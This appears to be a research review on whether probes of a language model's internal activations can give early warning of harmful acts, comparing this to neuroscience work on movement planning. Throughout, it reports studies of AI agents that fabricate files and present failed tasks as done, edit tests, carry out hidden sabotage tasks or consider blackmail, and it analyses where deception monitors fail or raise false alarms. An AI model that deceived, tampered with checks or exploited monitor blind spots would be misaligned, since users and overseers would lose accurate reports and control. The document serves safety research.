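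The team then suppressed these features and added one for "green" at different tokens, which affected the final word only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word there made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

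Lara and colleagues saw preparatory activity in monkeys grow until the movement began. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a different pattern in language models. Its linear probes predicted the rhyming word substantially better from activations at the end of the first line and at the newline than from activations at later tokens. In Gemma 3, the largest difference in accuracy between the newline and the first word of the new line was 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. A monitor that reads only the newest token could therefore pick up a weaker signal of a plan that the model is still following.

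Rhyming may encourage planning more than most tasks do, because the last word is so constrained. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen 3 models planned more, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. When models generated strings from a formal grammar, their activations before the first output carried information mainly about the next few tokens. When they had to find a path through a graph, those activations also carried information about much later steps.

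### Decisions before the reasoning starts

Monitors more often need to predict a model's actions than its rhymes. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) tested whether linear probes could use activations at the last token of a prompt to predict what a model would do after writing out some reasoning. The probes read layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, chosen so that at least 90% of these predictions were correct on separate examples.

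The probe was confident on 83% of prompts when predicting refusals of malicious requests. For questions that the model might consider unanswerable, it was confident on 44% of prompts in one dataset and 15% in another. It was right over 90% of the time. Across 27 classification datasets, using the probe's answer when it was confident and letting the model reason when it wasn't reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The probes did worse when the model's outputs were longer, and they could not predict whether the model's answer would be wrong.

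Much of this could be the probe detecting the type of request rather than a decision by the model. A request for malware looks different from a harmless one, and the model usually refuses the first and answers the second. A probe that detected malicious requests would predict most refusals even if the model decided whether to refuse later.

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how agents choose whether to call a tool, using two benchmarks and two models that reason before acting, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 95% in three. The AUROC dipped early in the reasoning and rose to almost 100% by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

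To test for a causal role, the team took the average activation before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αv

At the strongest settings, the intervention changed between 11% and 79% of choices when the models were allowed to reason. One model had no tool for playing music and at first reported this. After the intervention, it produced an argument for setting the volume as a substitute. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices.

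The direction clearly affects tool use, but the experiment doesn't show that the model had already made the decision before it began reasoning. The team added the vector both while the model read the prompt and throughout its answer, so the change may have occurred during the reasoning. At α = 12 or 30, the added vector was also many times larger than the normal difference between the two kinds of case. Adding the vector only at the last prompt token would better test whether the early state determines the decision.

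*Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that reasons about whether to act or abstain, and found no early decision. Over the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was between 64% and 68%, not statistically better than the 63.1% achieved from the text alone. At the end it reached 97.6%. Choices in that task seem to form late, although the paper warns that a probe at the end can also pick up what the model has just written.

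An early reading may also capture a default that the model later abandons. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model nearly always recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Jo gave its activations to a second language model trained to answer questions about activations. For activations taken just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk", but also in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. The samples are small, but the results fit a tendency towards "walk" that reasoning can sometimes override.

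Even when a probe reads an answer correctly in the middle of the reasoning, it may be detecting the next word rather than the model's eventual choice. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on puzzles with several possible answers. They took positions just before the model named a wrong candidate and trained one probe to identify that candidate and another to identify the model's final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions and a probe read all the preceding reasoning, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues could not tell which difference reversed the result.

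### Can a plan avoid affecting the next token?

In the motor cortex, a plan can lie in the output-null space because hundreds of neurons drive a few dozen muscles. A transformer's last layer has fewer inputs than outputs. Gemma 3 4B's final vector has 2,560 numbers, but the model scores every token in a vocabulary many times larger. A miniature version might have two numbers, a and b, and three tokens whose scores are a, b and a + b. A change to the vector does not affect the next-token probabilities only if it changes all three scores by the same amount. The changes in a, b and a + b can be equal only if they are all zero, so this model has no null directions. A real transformer may still have directions whose effect is too small to matter.

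Lower layers have more room for a plan that doesn't affect the current token's output. A direction at layer 20 may have no influence on that output and still matter because a later token retrieves it through attention. Within the prompt, a plan doesn't have to avoid the output directions, because the software discards the model's predictions for tokens already in the prompt. Discarding them is, in effect, the kind of gate that Kaufman, Churchland and Shenoy looked for in the motor cortex and did not find.

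*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why an activation might predict later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token specifically for use at later ones. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. The paper found little pre-caching in the small model GPT-2 but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined a linear map that uses Gemma 2's activations to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that serve the next token directly. So a probe can forecast later text without reading a plan the model has stored, and it might miss such a plan.

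The rhyming couplets show that a plan for one word can be present while the model is about to write another. They don't show that the plan lies in null directions, and the "rabbit" features did influence some of the words before the rhyme. To test whether it does, researchers could remove from the newline's activation every direction that noticeably changes the next token, then check whether a probe can still read the rhyme from what remains and whether editing what remains still changes the rhyme.

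A monitor can find a plan stored this way without reading a trajectory. It can read the activations at the newline, pool them over all the tokens, or, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, add a question so that attention brings the stored information to the token being read.

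## Does a signal that grows before the act show a forming intention?

When monkeys chose for themselves when to reach, Lara and colleagues saw preparatory activity grow until the movement began. Neuroscientists have known about a similar rise before human movements for sixty years and still disagree about what it means. Their disagreement is a reason for caution about interpreting a probe score that climbs before a harmful action as a decision taking shape.

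In 1964 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke asked volunteers to flex a finger whenever they chose while scalp electrodes measured voltage, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). They lined up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaged them. The average voltage over the motor areas grew slowly more negative from about 1.5 seconds before the finger moved, a build-up called the readiness potential (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018, *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*).

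In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet had volunteers watch a dot circle a clock face, move whenever they liked, and report where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential began 500 to 800 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare a voluntary movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it. If so, an observer with electrodes could detect a commitment to act well before the act.

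### A ramp made by averaging backwards

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the build-up might not reflect a commitment at all. Their model is a leaky accumulator, a running total that gains from its inputs and loses a fraction of itself at every moment. In each small time step Δt, the total x changes by

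Δx = (I − kx) Δt + c ξ √Δt

I is a weak constant push that represents the general demand to move at some point in the trial. The leak k pulls x back towards zero, ξ is a fresh random number at each step, and c sets the strength of this noise. The movement follows when x crosses a threshold. With the team's values of I = 0.11 and k = 0.5, the push alone would bring x to I/k = 0.22 and hold it there, below the threshold of 0.298. Noise has to carry x the rest of the way, so it determines when the movement happens.

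A coarse version with steps of one second shows where the ramp comes from. With c = 0.1, each new total is half the old one, plus 0.11, plus 0.1 times a random number. A total of 0.16 followed by a random number of −1 gives 0.08 + 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.09. The table shows three runs, made with invented random numbers and lined up at the crossing:

| Run | 5 s before | 4 s before | 3 s before | 2 s before | 1 s before | Crossing |
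|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| C | | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The average climbs smoothly, although the individual runs wander. Every run is high at the crossing by definition, and tends to be fairly high just before it because x changes gradually. Run C also reached 0.26 four seconds before it crossed, then fell back, but the average curve doesn't show that fall. An observer who saw 0.26 or 0.27 in run C could not have known from that value alone whether a movement was about to follow.

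Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long 14 volunteers waited before moving. The same settings then closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96). On this account, the decision to move comes when x crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People report feeling the urge to move at roughly the same time as this crossing.

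If activity always drifts toward and away from the threshold, as the model assumes, people should respond faster to a sudden signal when their activity happens to be near it. To test this, the team interrupted volunteers with clicks at random times and told them to press the button as soon as they heard one. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative on trials with fast responses than on trials with slow ones. The volunteers couldn't have been preparing for clicks they couldn't predict, and the fast responses did not come later in the trial than the slow ones.

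Schurger and colleagues concluded that false alarms will limit devices that try to read the intention to move from slow brain signals, because fluctuations often approach the threshold for movement without crossing it.

### Rival explanations of the same ramp

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly. They also dispute how much noise contributes to reaching the threshold in Schurger's model. They ran the model 10,000 times and summed each input up to the threshold crossing. On average, the constant input contributed 0.7 and the noise about zero. The constant input therefore supplies most of the movement towards the threshold, though noise still explains why trials differ in length. When they removed the constant input, the model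 still produced a typical readiness potential but no longer matched the waiting times.

Their main objection is that a model with no noise during the trial also fits the data. In a linear ballistic accumulator, the starting level and the slope are drawn at random when the trial begins, and the total then rises in a straight line to the threshold. This model gives waiting times and a readiness potential similar to those in Schurger's model, and it also predicts faster responses to a click when the total is high. But a monitor that could read the level and slope early in the trial could predict exactly when the movement would come, whereas in Schurger's model the time isn't settled until shortly before the total crosses the threshold.

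In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tried to separate these accounts by having volunteers press a key whenever they felt like it. If a tone sounded first, the volunteers had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to press. The EEG before the tone was the same whether they answered yes or no. A build-up was clear only when the tone came too late for them to stop. When the team combined these late-tone trials with the "yes" trials, a build-up seemed to precede reported preparation, which may explain why earlier studies had found one.

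The noisy accumulator model fitted these results, but the ballistic model and a model in which an early unconscious decision starts the ramp did not. The accumulator's fit depends on the assumption that people based their answers on how activity changed just after the tone. That assumption was chosen to explain the data, and volunteers reported preparation on only about 20 trials each, so the result favours Schurger's account but does not establish it.

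Other findings suggest that noise alone does not explain the signal. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), 22 volunteers waited for a dot pattern to start moving and could give up waiting by pressing two keys. In other blocks, a change of colour told them when to press. Over the last 1.5 seconds before both kinds of press, the EEG became more alike from trial to trial, but more so when the volunteers had chosen the moment themselves. Setting every recording to zero at the press causes part of this convergence, but the team did that in both conditions. The accumulator model reproduced the difference only when its noise shrank before a self-chosen press and grew before a cued one. Something more systematic than a chance run of noise therefore seems to precede a self-chosen action.

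The readiness potential also varies with the movement that follows. *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* reports that the potential was larger when volunteers bent the elbow against a heavier load, and smaller for slower movements. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, link it to what people expect their action to cause. Pure noise would not depend on the load or the expected outcome, but the signal could still mix noise with some preparation.

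Whether the ramp appears at all may depend on the kind of choice. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* reports a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices but no significant one before deliberate choices, though the statistical evidence for its absence there was inconclusive.

Schurger revised the model in 2018 in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*. He replaced the independent random numbers with noise that drifts slowly, as brain activity does, and suggested that the EEG may show the accumulator's input instead of its total. The new version predicted that the ramp's shape would depend on how long people waited, and Schurger found this relationship in the earlier recordings. Gavenas and colleagues did not find the expected difference in their own recordings. At least three mechanisms can produce much the same average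 curve.

### Steps that average to a ramp

A ramp in the average can also hide sudden changes in individual trials. If a signal jumps from 0 to 1 at time 1 in the first of ten trials, at time 2 in the second, and so on up to time 10, then five trials are at 1 and five are at 0 at time 5, so the average is 0.5. At time 6 it is 0.6. The average rises in a straight line, although no trial ever has a value between 0 and 1.

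Neurons in part of the monkey's parietal cortex appear to fire gradually faster, on average, while the animal judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. Neuroscientists have argued over whether the firing rate climbs or jumps within each trial. In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues reported that a model with one sudden jump per trial fitted the spikes better than a model with a gradual drift for most of the cells they analysed. Michael Shadlen and colleagues disputed the analysis. In 2019 a team that included Latimer found that a more flexible ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. A single trial rarely shows whether the rate climbed or jumped, because a neuron may fire only a spike or two in the time that matters.

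Whether each run's score climbs gradually or jumps matters for a warning system. If every run climbs gradually, an average score of 0.5 at time 5 means that each run is halfway to the act, and a low threshold would catch them all early. If the runs jump, half of them already show the full signal by then and the other half show none, so no threshold helps. Averaging the probe-score curves that Chrabąszcz and colleagues study would hide this distinction, but plotting individual curves could reveal it.

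An AUROC that rises over time is open to the same two readings, because it too summarises many runs. Suppose that a share f of bad runs has jumped to an unmistakable score while the rest look exactly like good runs. The monitor ranks the first group correctly every time and guesses on the others, so

AUROC = f + (1 − f)/2

If 60% have jumped, this gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 80%. A monitor could therefore go from 50% to 80% over ten steps without the signal growing gradually in any run.

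### Agents that will later deceive

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for an early signal of deception in agents running on Qwen3-14B. Each task contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool, a missing file or a file that lacked the necessary information. Nobody told the agents to deceive. Some reported the problem, while others guessed or fabricated a file and presented the task as done. The team identified the decisive step of each run, where the agent's behaviour first showed whether it would deceive, and used only activations from before that step. They had 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half honest and half deceptive.

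For every layer, the team averaged the activations over the tokens that the model wrote in each step, and then averaged the steps. A small network compresses the result to 300 numbers, which the detector uses, together with the original averages, to compare a new run with the training runs:

score = distance from honest runs − distance from deceptive runs

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of examples differ. Here, one set has a single example and the other has many. Li and colleagues call their analysis trajectory-level, but the detector is a pooled monitor, because shuffling the steps would not change the average.

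To see how early the signal appears, they removed the last few steps before the decisive one and trained a new detector each time:

| Steps removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 89.4% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Li and colleagues then applied the same eight detectors, without retraining, to the beginning of each run. With only the first step, the average AUROC was 51.2%, which is close to guessing. With the first ten steps, it rose to 80.0%. They conclude that the signal builds up as the agent works and is present well before the deception.

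The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. In a run with eight steps before the decisive one, removing the last seven leaves only the first step, on which the detectors did no better than chance. Longer runs leave more, but even with ten steps the best detector reached only 85.3%, compared with 90.4% when the last seven steps were missing. A signal that builds steadily should also weaken as the most recent steps are removed, but this one did not.

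Run length could explain the pattern. Suppose honest runs have 9 steps before the decisive one and deceptive runs have 14. After seven steps are removed, the detector gets an average over 2 steps for an honest run and 7 for a deceptive one. These averages will differ even if the model represents nothing about deception, because later steps come after more text and more failed attempts. A detector could learn to tell short averages from long ones, and removing steps would make this easier by raising the ratio of their lengths from 14/9 to 7/2. Counting from the start gives every run the same number of steps, which removes this cue. The same explanation would work if honest runs were longer.

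The selection of runs is another possible cause. After seven steps are removed, only runs that had at least eight steps before the decisive one have any left. Li and colleagues note that the longer runs come from two of their five task types, both with several stages. The remaining runs may be easier to classify. All eight detectors scored between 88.7% and 91.4% on them, regardless of which version of the data they were trained on, compared with 78.2% to 89.4% on the complete data.

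Selection probably also affects the figures for steps counted from the start of a run. When the average covered the first eleven steps instead of ten, most detectors fell back to around chance. One more step should barely change any run's score, because the first ten steps still make up ten-elevenths of the average. The fall more likely comes from losing the runs that had only ten steps, and perhaps from having few runs left. Losing shorter runs at earlier cutoffs could have contributed to the rise.

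Neither explanation is established, because Li and colleagues don't report the lengths of honest and deceptive runs or how many runs each figure includes. The early scores could also be low because the detectors were trained on longer averages, and they might do better if retrained on first steps. The team trained the detector with a penalty for relying on differences between task types, but the penalty doesn't address length. A classifier given only the number of steps would show how much length can explain. To test whether the signal grows, the team could follow one fixed set of long runs, with honest and deceptive ones matched for length, and retrain the detector at each step.

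### Changing the outcome by steering

Li and colleagues also tried to change what the agents did. For each task type, they subtracted the average activation of deceptive runs from that of honest ones, then averaged these differences across types. When the detector flagged a test run, they added twice the resulting vector to the model's activations at every layer as the run continued.

| Flagged test runs | Number | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
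|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive without steering | 216 | 121 (56.0%) | 88 | 7 |
| Honest without steering | 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 13 | 0 |

Steering with the vector raised the share of honest outcomes over the whole test set from 50.0% to 71.6%. In more than half of the flagged deceptive runs, the outcome could still be changed when the detector raised the alarm. This is useful for prevention, but it is evidence against reading the early signal as a commitment. The steering continued after the alarm, so it may have worked by changing the decisive step itself.

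In the second row, steering towards honesty made 13 of 48 honest runs deceptive, which complicates the result. Some runs may have been so sensitive that any disturbance could change the outcome in either direction. If a random push turned deceptive runs honest at the same 27% rate, it would account for about 58 of the 121 successes. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

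### How likely is the act, given the signal?

Monitoring requires knowing how often a rise in the signal is followed by an act. Averaging backwards from a movement shows instead how often an act is preceded by a rise, which can be very different. Peixoto and colleagues measured what a monitor needs when they stopped the dots once the signal reached a chosen level and then observed what the monkey did. Li and colleagues aligned their runs at the decisive step, but a monitor has to work during the run, when no one can know that this step is seven steps away or that it will come at all.

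Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(bad | alarm) = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where r is the share of runs that are bad, d the share of bad runs that the monitor catches and f its false-positive rate. In the earlier example of 100,000 agent actions, where r was one in 1,000, d 40% and f 5%, only about 0.8% of alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.04%.

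Li and colleagues' detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive test runs and 48 of the 250 honest ones, so 82% of its alarms were right. That percentage depends on half of the runs being deceptive. If the detector flagged deceptive and honest runs at the same rates where only one run in 1,000 was deceptive, about 0.4% of its alarms would be right, because nearly all of them would come from honest runs.

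An alarm that is right 0.8% of the time can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, because the runs it flags are eight times as likely as average to be bad.

Taking more readings makes a false alarm more likely during a run. Li and colleagues let their agents take up to 30 turns. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn, it will raise at least one in 26% of harmless 30-turn runs (1 − 0.99³⁰). Real scores are correlated from one turn to the next, which lowers the figure, but a developer should still measure false alarms per run as well as per reading. A score that fluctuates like Schurger's accumulator will sometimes come close to the threshold in runs where nothing happens.

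### Continuing many times from the same point

Language models allow a more direct test of how settled an outcome is. A researcher can save a run at some step, let the model continue from that text 100 times with different random draws, and count how many continuations end in deception. If 30 do, the chance of deception at that point is about 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Repeating this at every step shows how the chance of deception changes over a single run. Neuroscientists can't do the same with a brain, because they can't return an animal to an earlier state and make it choose again.

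Such a curve would distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise without averaging over different runs. If the chance of deception stays near 30% for five steps and is 90% after the sixth, something in the sixth step largely settled the outcome. If it rises by ten points at each step, the outcome was settled gradually.

The curve also shows the limit on any monitor's accuracy. When the chance is 60%, the best possible prediction at that point, from the text or the activations, is right 60% of the time, because the outcome still depends on random draws that haven't happened yet. If a probe's scores closely follow the resampled chances, its remaining errors come from those draws. Otherwise, the probe is missing something that the text so far already determines.

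Resampling also shows why backward averaging misleads even when the averaged quantity is exactly right. Suppose every run starts with a 50% chance of deception. By halfway, chance events have moved half the runs to 75% and half to 25%, and by the end each run is either deceptive or honest. Of the runs that end in deception, three-quarters were at 75% halfway and one-quarter were at 25%, so their average rose from 50% at the start to 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5% halfway.

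| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average over runs that end in deception | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |

The second row rises, although the runs were identical at the start and the average chance over all runs never changed. Selecting runs by how they end is enough to produce the rise. Researchers should therefore expect a rising average before deception whenever outcomes become more certain over time, whether or not the agent forms a plan early on.

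Resampling requires a temperature above 0, but Li and colleagues ran their agents at 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and every continuation from a given point would be the same apart from rounding and any changes in the tools. Raising the temperature may itself change how often the agent deceives. The tools also have to be reset to their state when the run was saved, which is easy in a simulated environment but impossible after an agent has sent a real email. Sampling 100 continuations from each of 20 steps takes 2,000 partial runs to analyse a single run. That is too slow for a monitor that has to act before a tool call, but practical for checking a probe on a few dozen runs before relying on it.

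## Do the readings show the model's intent or its situation?

A probe's scores might follow the chance that an agent will deceive only because the probe recognises the kinds of task in which agents often do. Take a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests and is also able to edit the tests. A monitor that raises an alarm before the agent tampers with a test might have detected any of four things:

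| What the monitor detects | In the example |
|---|---|
| A harmful request | The user asked for faked test results |
| A tempting situation | The bug is hard and the test files are open to editing |
| A plan of the model's own | Nobody asked for it, but an internal state that favours editing the tests is already shaping the agent's steps |
| An act under way | The agent is writing the command that changes a test |

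A monitor that detects the model's situation rather than its intent raises a false alarm whenever the model could tamper but doesn't. If agents tamper in 10% of the runs where the bug is hard and the tests are editable, a perfect detector of that situation flags all of these runs, and nine in ten of the flags are false alarms. Reviewers can still use the flags to choose runs for a closer look, but not to predict which of those runs will involve tampering.

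Behaviour that looks deceptive does not by itself show a plan to deceive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of its runs it trades and then denies it, which looks like deceit, although nothing in the system favours a denial because it misleads anyone. To test for something stronger, Shkolnikov compares denying a trade that took place, which protects the gain, with admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If a model favours the first falsehood but not the second, the advantage of misleading the user is probably affecting its output. Even then, the strategy may come from the prompt or the training data. The source matters for claims about a model's character, but much less for a monitor, which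 has to stop the harm whatever the source.

### What the benchmarks label

In most tests of trajectory monitors, the labels describe the user's request. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions from token to token, and labels each prompt as a jailbreak (an attempt to get past the model's safety training) or harmless. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, as do the tests of Doda's path models and of the monitor for diffusion models. In such papers, "intent" usually means the user's intent.

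*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) studies attacks that unfold over a conversation. The monitor reads the last token's activation after each user message and combines it with five numbers that describe the activations' path so far, such as the distance from the previous reading and the total distance travelled. On synthetic conversations, adding these numbers raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8%. The labels mark when the user is harmless, steering towards an attack, or attacking.

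This is a gain from following a path, but a long path does not necessarily mean an attack. A harmless user who moves from a recipe to a tax question to a poem also moves the activations a long way. Kulkarni leaves the obvious control, harmless conversations on matching topics, to future work. Probes trained only on the synthetic data raised false alarms on 99.1% of harmless real conversations. Training on a mixture that included real conversations brought the best model's false-positive rate down to 2.4%, and that model detected 89.4% of attacks.

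Some benchmarks label what the model writes. In TrajGuard, the system by Liu and colleagues, a language model judge classifies the answer and uses the request only as context. Chrabąszcz and colleagues label the model's final answers in some of their data and leave deception to future work. In both cases, though, most of the harmful answers comply with harmful requests, so a monitor can do well by detecting either the request or the answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) gives a clearer example of detecting an act in progress. It reports that activations often reveal reward hacking while the visible text still looks harmless or ambiguous.

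The sabotage tests that Hollinsworth and colleagues ran also label the agent's actions rather than its intent. The agent has instructions for its hidden side task from the start, but the tests label the steps before it begins that task as negatives. A probe that detected the plan early would therefore score worse.

Li and colleagues come closest to testing for a plan, because nobody told their agents to deceive and the detector used only activations from before the decisive step. But their labels are based on what the agents did, and they warn against treating the signal as direct evidence of intent. The agents also ran at temperature 0, without random sampling, so honest and deceptive runs must usually have come from different tasks. The detector could therefore have learned which tasks lead this model to deceive.

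### Three readings that failed as warnings

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) asked whether internal readings could warn of harmful text or tool actions before a model produced them. They tested three methods on three models, and none of the methods gave a reliable warning.

One method used a direction that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model, with an AUROC of 100%. But the score never crossed its threshold in an audit of 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe passage already placed in its reply. The true detection rate for such continuations is therefore probably below 1%.

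A monitor can have a perfect AUROC and still never fire, because the AUROC describes only the two groups it compares. Suppose the original model scores between −2 and −1, the fine-tuned model scores between 1 and 2, and the threshold is 0. On a different kind of text, every score could be negative whatever the model is about to do. Fine-tuning changes many things about a network, and a direction that picks up any of them will separate the two versions.

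In Llama 3.1 8B, the team trained probes on the last token of unsafe passages placed in the model's reply. The probes identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 80.1%, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the team trained probes on one domain and tested them on another, five of the six combinations showed no gain.

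A probe can reach an AUROC of about 80% by recognising only the domain. Suppose there are three domains with 100 cases each, and the model continues unsafely in 90, 90 and 40 of them. Always guessing "unsafe" is right in 220 of 300 cases, or 73%. A probe that recognises only the domain can guess "unsafe" in the first two and "safe" in the third, which is right in 240 cases, or 80%. Its AUROC is 78%, although it does no better than chance within any one domain. This example is invented and doesn't prove that the Llama probe worked this way, but a probe that did would produce a similar pair of results and would also fail to transfer.

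The last method used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotion, but when Fomin and colleagues compared two runs that began the same way, the model's states were indistinguishable until the first input that differed. Steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific when the team compared it with steering along unrelated learned directions, such as those for cats, weather, sports and geography.

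The result for the shared beginning follows from the fact that the text so far determines a transformer's activations. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which a model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Suppose two runs are identical up to the final question, and sampling then produces 7 in one and 4 in the other. Neither number can have been chosen beforehand, because the two runs had the same internal state. Before the split, the activations could hold at most a tendency, such as a 30% chance of answering 7.

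These are three case studies, and a better probe might succeed where these probes failed. But the studies show that a reading can separate its training groups perfectly, or have a sensible meaning, and still be useless as a warning.

### Would following the readings over time help?

Trajectories offer the most help when the situation adds a constant amount to the score. Write the score at token t as

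s(t) = c + p(t)

where c depends on the domain and p(t) on what the model is about to do. Subtracting an early reading from a later one gives p(t₂) − p(t₁), and c cancels. Suppose a coding task moves from 2.0 to 2.1 while a finance task moves from 0.5 to 1.5. A snapshot at the end ranks the coding task as more dangerous, but the change in score ranks the finance task higher. A monitor of this kind might repair some of the failures across domains in Llama. It would need only two readings rather than the whole curve.

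The subtraction also removes any plan that was present at the first reading. In agent tasks, the situation changes during the task. When a tool breaks halfway through, c changes both for agents that will report the failure and for agents that will hide it. Kulkarni's path length has the same weakness, since it grows whenever the conversation changes for any reason.

Tracking the Qwen direction over time would give a curve that stays below the threshold. A new classifier might find a pattern in that curve, but it would need labels for what the model did next, and a snapshot probe could learn from the same labels. If two runs share a beginning, a trajectory can't tell them apart before they diverge, because every earlier activation is the same too. Taking more readings along a direction also doesn't resolve the doubts about steering, which concern what the direction means.

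### From instructed to spontaneous deception

Researchers can produce instructed lies in any quantity, so they often train deception probes on them. The linear decoder in Kaufman's maze experiment is an encouraging precedent, since it was trained on forced choices and also worked on free ones. It did so because activity in the motor areas was similar whenever the monkey was about to make the same movement. For deception probes to transfer from instructed lies to uninstructed ones, the two kinds of lie must also share something that produces similar activations in the model.

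Research on people has also had trouble separating intent from situation. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that volunteers whom an experimenter tells to lie never face the decision whether to be truthful. When a language model is told to lie, the instruction is also part of the text, so a probe can learn to recognise it. Natarajan and colleagues infer that their probes detect intent to deceive, because performance depended far more on the instructions in the system prompt than on the training data, but probes that detect the wording or meaning of those instructions could give the same result.

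*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but did not instruct it to.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, answer tokens | 91.8% |
| Spontaneous, answer tokens | Spontaneous, answer tokens | 98.1% |
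| Spontaneous, answer tokens | Instructed, answer tokens | 99.9% |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 60.4% |

The instructed probe transferred well, but the last row, which matters most for early warning, shows almost no linear signal of spontaneous deception before the answer began. The high figures come from tokens of the answer, where the deceptive text is already appearing, so they are evidence of detecting deception in progress rather than a plan to deceive. Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed answers also failed on spontaneous ones, identifying only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions.

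*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for linear probes that read the end of an answer. The probes scored a deceptive answer higher than a truthful answer to the same prompt 90% to 100% of the time when the model was instructed to deceive, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it deceived spontaneously. At the threshold in use, they flagged 9% of the spontaneous cases in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

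When honest and deceptive answers come from the same prompt, a detector can't use the scenario to tell them apart. In Luikham's comparison, the answers can come from different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The spontaneous lies in the second study were also subtle. Many worked by omission or euphemism, and one disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful answer. The team therefore doesn't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The instructed and spontaneous lies may have been different behaviours, like the different movements in the monkey experiment.

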